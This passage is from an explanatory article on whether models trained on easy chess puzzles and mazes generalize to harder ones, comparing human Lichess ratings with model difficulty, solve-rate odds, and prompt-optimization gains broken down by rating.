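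The next 100,000 puzzles are only somewhat harder than the training set. On much harder puzzles, Bansal and colleagues found that both changes still helped, but they saw "an apparent ceiling" on generalization. This resembles OpenAI's result, where training on easy puzzles helped on puzzles rated well above the cap but not on the highest-rated ones.

The mazes showed no such ceiling. With both changes, networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes, while the earlier kinds of network solved none. A larger maze mostly requires more of the same steps. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024), a study of recurrent networks, points out that difficulty in chess does not come from size, because every board has 64 squares. A higher-rated puzzle may require an idea that is rare in easy puzzles, and repeating a procedure learned on easy puzzles won't necessarily find it. Schwarzschild and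 colleagues had already warned that Lichess ratings might be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

### What a human rating says about difficulty for a model

Lichess ratings measure how well people find a puzzle's whole solution, but OpenAI's models and these recurrent networks had to find only the first move. If the ratings were a poor measure of how hard puzzles are for a model, splitting the puzzles by rating would do little to separate the ones it finds easy from the ones it finds hard.

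Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, checked this with 559 test puzzles rated from 400 to 2,800. The language models had to get every move of the solution right. Solve rates fell steadily as ratings rose, but less steeply than the Elo formula predicts for people. The table shows how the odds of solving a puzzle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) change when the puzzle's rating rises by 200 points. The last column applies each figure to a solver who starts with a 50% chance of success.

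| | Odds multiplied by | New chance of solving |
|---|---|---|
| Models, solutions of one or two moves | 0.72 | 42% |
| Models, solutions of three to five moves | 0.45 | 31% |
| Elo formula | 0.32 | 24% |

The difference grows over a wider range of ratings. At the rate for short solutions, a model that solves 75% of puzzles rated 500 would solve about 23% of those rated 1,900, whereas by the Elo formula a person who did equally well at 500 would solve only about 0.1%. A rating cap therefore separates easy puzzles from hard ones much less sharply for a model than for a person, which could be one reason OpenAI's models improved so far beyond their caps.

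In this set, all the puzzles with short solutions were rated below 2000 and all those with longer solutions were rated above it, so the steeper fall in the second row could come from length, rating or both. The figures also appear to combine models of very different strength. This makes the decline look gentler than it is for any one model, because weak models fail most puzzles at every rating while strong models still solve some of the hard puzzles.

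Lesort and colleagues also recorded accuracy on each move of a solution. Models were often most accurate on the last move, most clearly in five-move solutions. The researchers suggest that the first move is harder because it requires foreseeing the whole line. Scoring only the first move therefore does not seem, on average, to select the easy part of a solution.

Another way to make the rating match the scored move is to use only one-move puzzles. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of six datasets with numerical difficulty scores, does this for its chess puzzles. The chess scores come from human results on Lichess, while three of the other datasets use the results of thousands of language models. Each chess puzzle also comes with a sequence of moves leading to its position, so researchers can test models that read game records.

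A fair test on one-move puzzles should accept any move that gives checkmate, not just the stored solution. These puzzles leave out the long combinations that make many chess positions hard, so solving the highest-rated puzzles would not show that a model had learned to look further ahead.

Ding and colleagues describe more favourable evidence from outside chess. In a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues, language models finetuned on easy data often did at least as well on hard problems as models finetuned on hard data. This led to the suggestion that collecting correct labels for easy problems may be a better use of effort than collecting expensive, unreliable ones for hard problems. Ding and colleagues note that the study used coarse difficulty levels. A simple division into easy and hard could miss a boundary like the one in OpenAI's chess results, where training on easy puzzles helped at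 1500 but not above 2000.

### Gains split by rating in later work

In their main experiment, Lesort and colleagues found gains mostly on easier puzzles, even though the training set included hard ones. They left the models' weights unchanged and used six automatic methods to search for better prompts by rewriting the instructions, adding solved examples or both. The 559 puzzles used in the search covered the same range of ratings and lengths as the test set.

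Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, improved the most, from solving 26.3% of the test puzzles to 33.9%. The researchers split the results by puzzle rating for this model and two others that improved significantly. Nearly all the gains were on puzzles rated below 2200, and only Flash Lite improved on those rated 2000 to 2200. Some models also failed to improve in some of the easier rating ranges. For example, Qwen3.8 27B improved overall but lost 0.8 percentage points on puzzles rated 1400 to 1600.

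If a model trained on easy puzzles doesn't improve on hard ones, the easy training puzzles may not be the reason. A test of easy-to-hard generalization therefore also needs a model trained on puzzles of every difficulty, as in OpenAI's experiment. The two studies are not directly comparable, because a new prompt may bring out less of a model's ability than finetuning does.

They also scored hard puzzles differently. Although the three models hardly improved at completing long solutions, their accuracy on individual moves rose at most points in those solutions. If a model finds each move of a five-move solution half the time, independently of the others, it completes the solution 3% of the time. With 60% accuracy on each move, it still completes the solution only 8% of the time. Scoring whole solutions can therefore hide progress that first-move accuracy would reveal. OpenAI scored only first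 moves and still found no gain above 2000, so whole-solution scoring can't explain its result.

Lesort and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning levelled off at 25% to 30% puzzle accuracy. This method might seem better suited to hard puzzles, since a model can try many moves and learn from those that succeed, but Hwang and colleagues suggested that general-purpose base models lack the internal representations needed to keep track of the board. If so, the models should make mistakes even in easy puzzles, particularly in positions with many pieces. If they instead solve most easy puzzles and almost no hard ones, they more likely lack chess ideas or the ability to calculate. Overall accuracy could be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires results split by puzzle rating.
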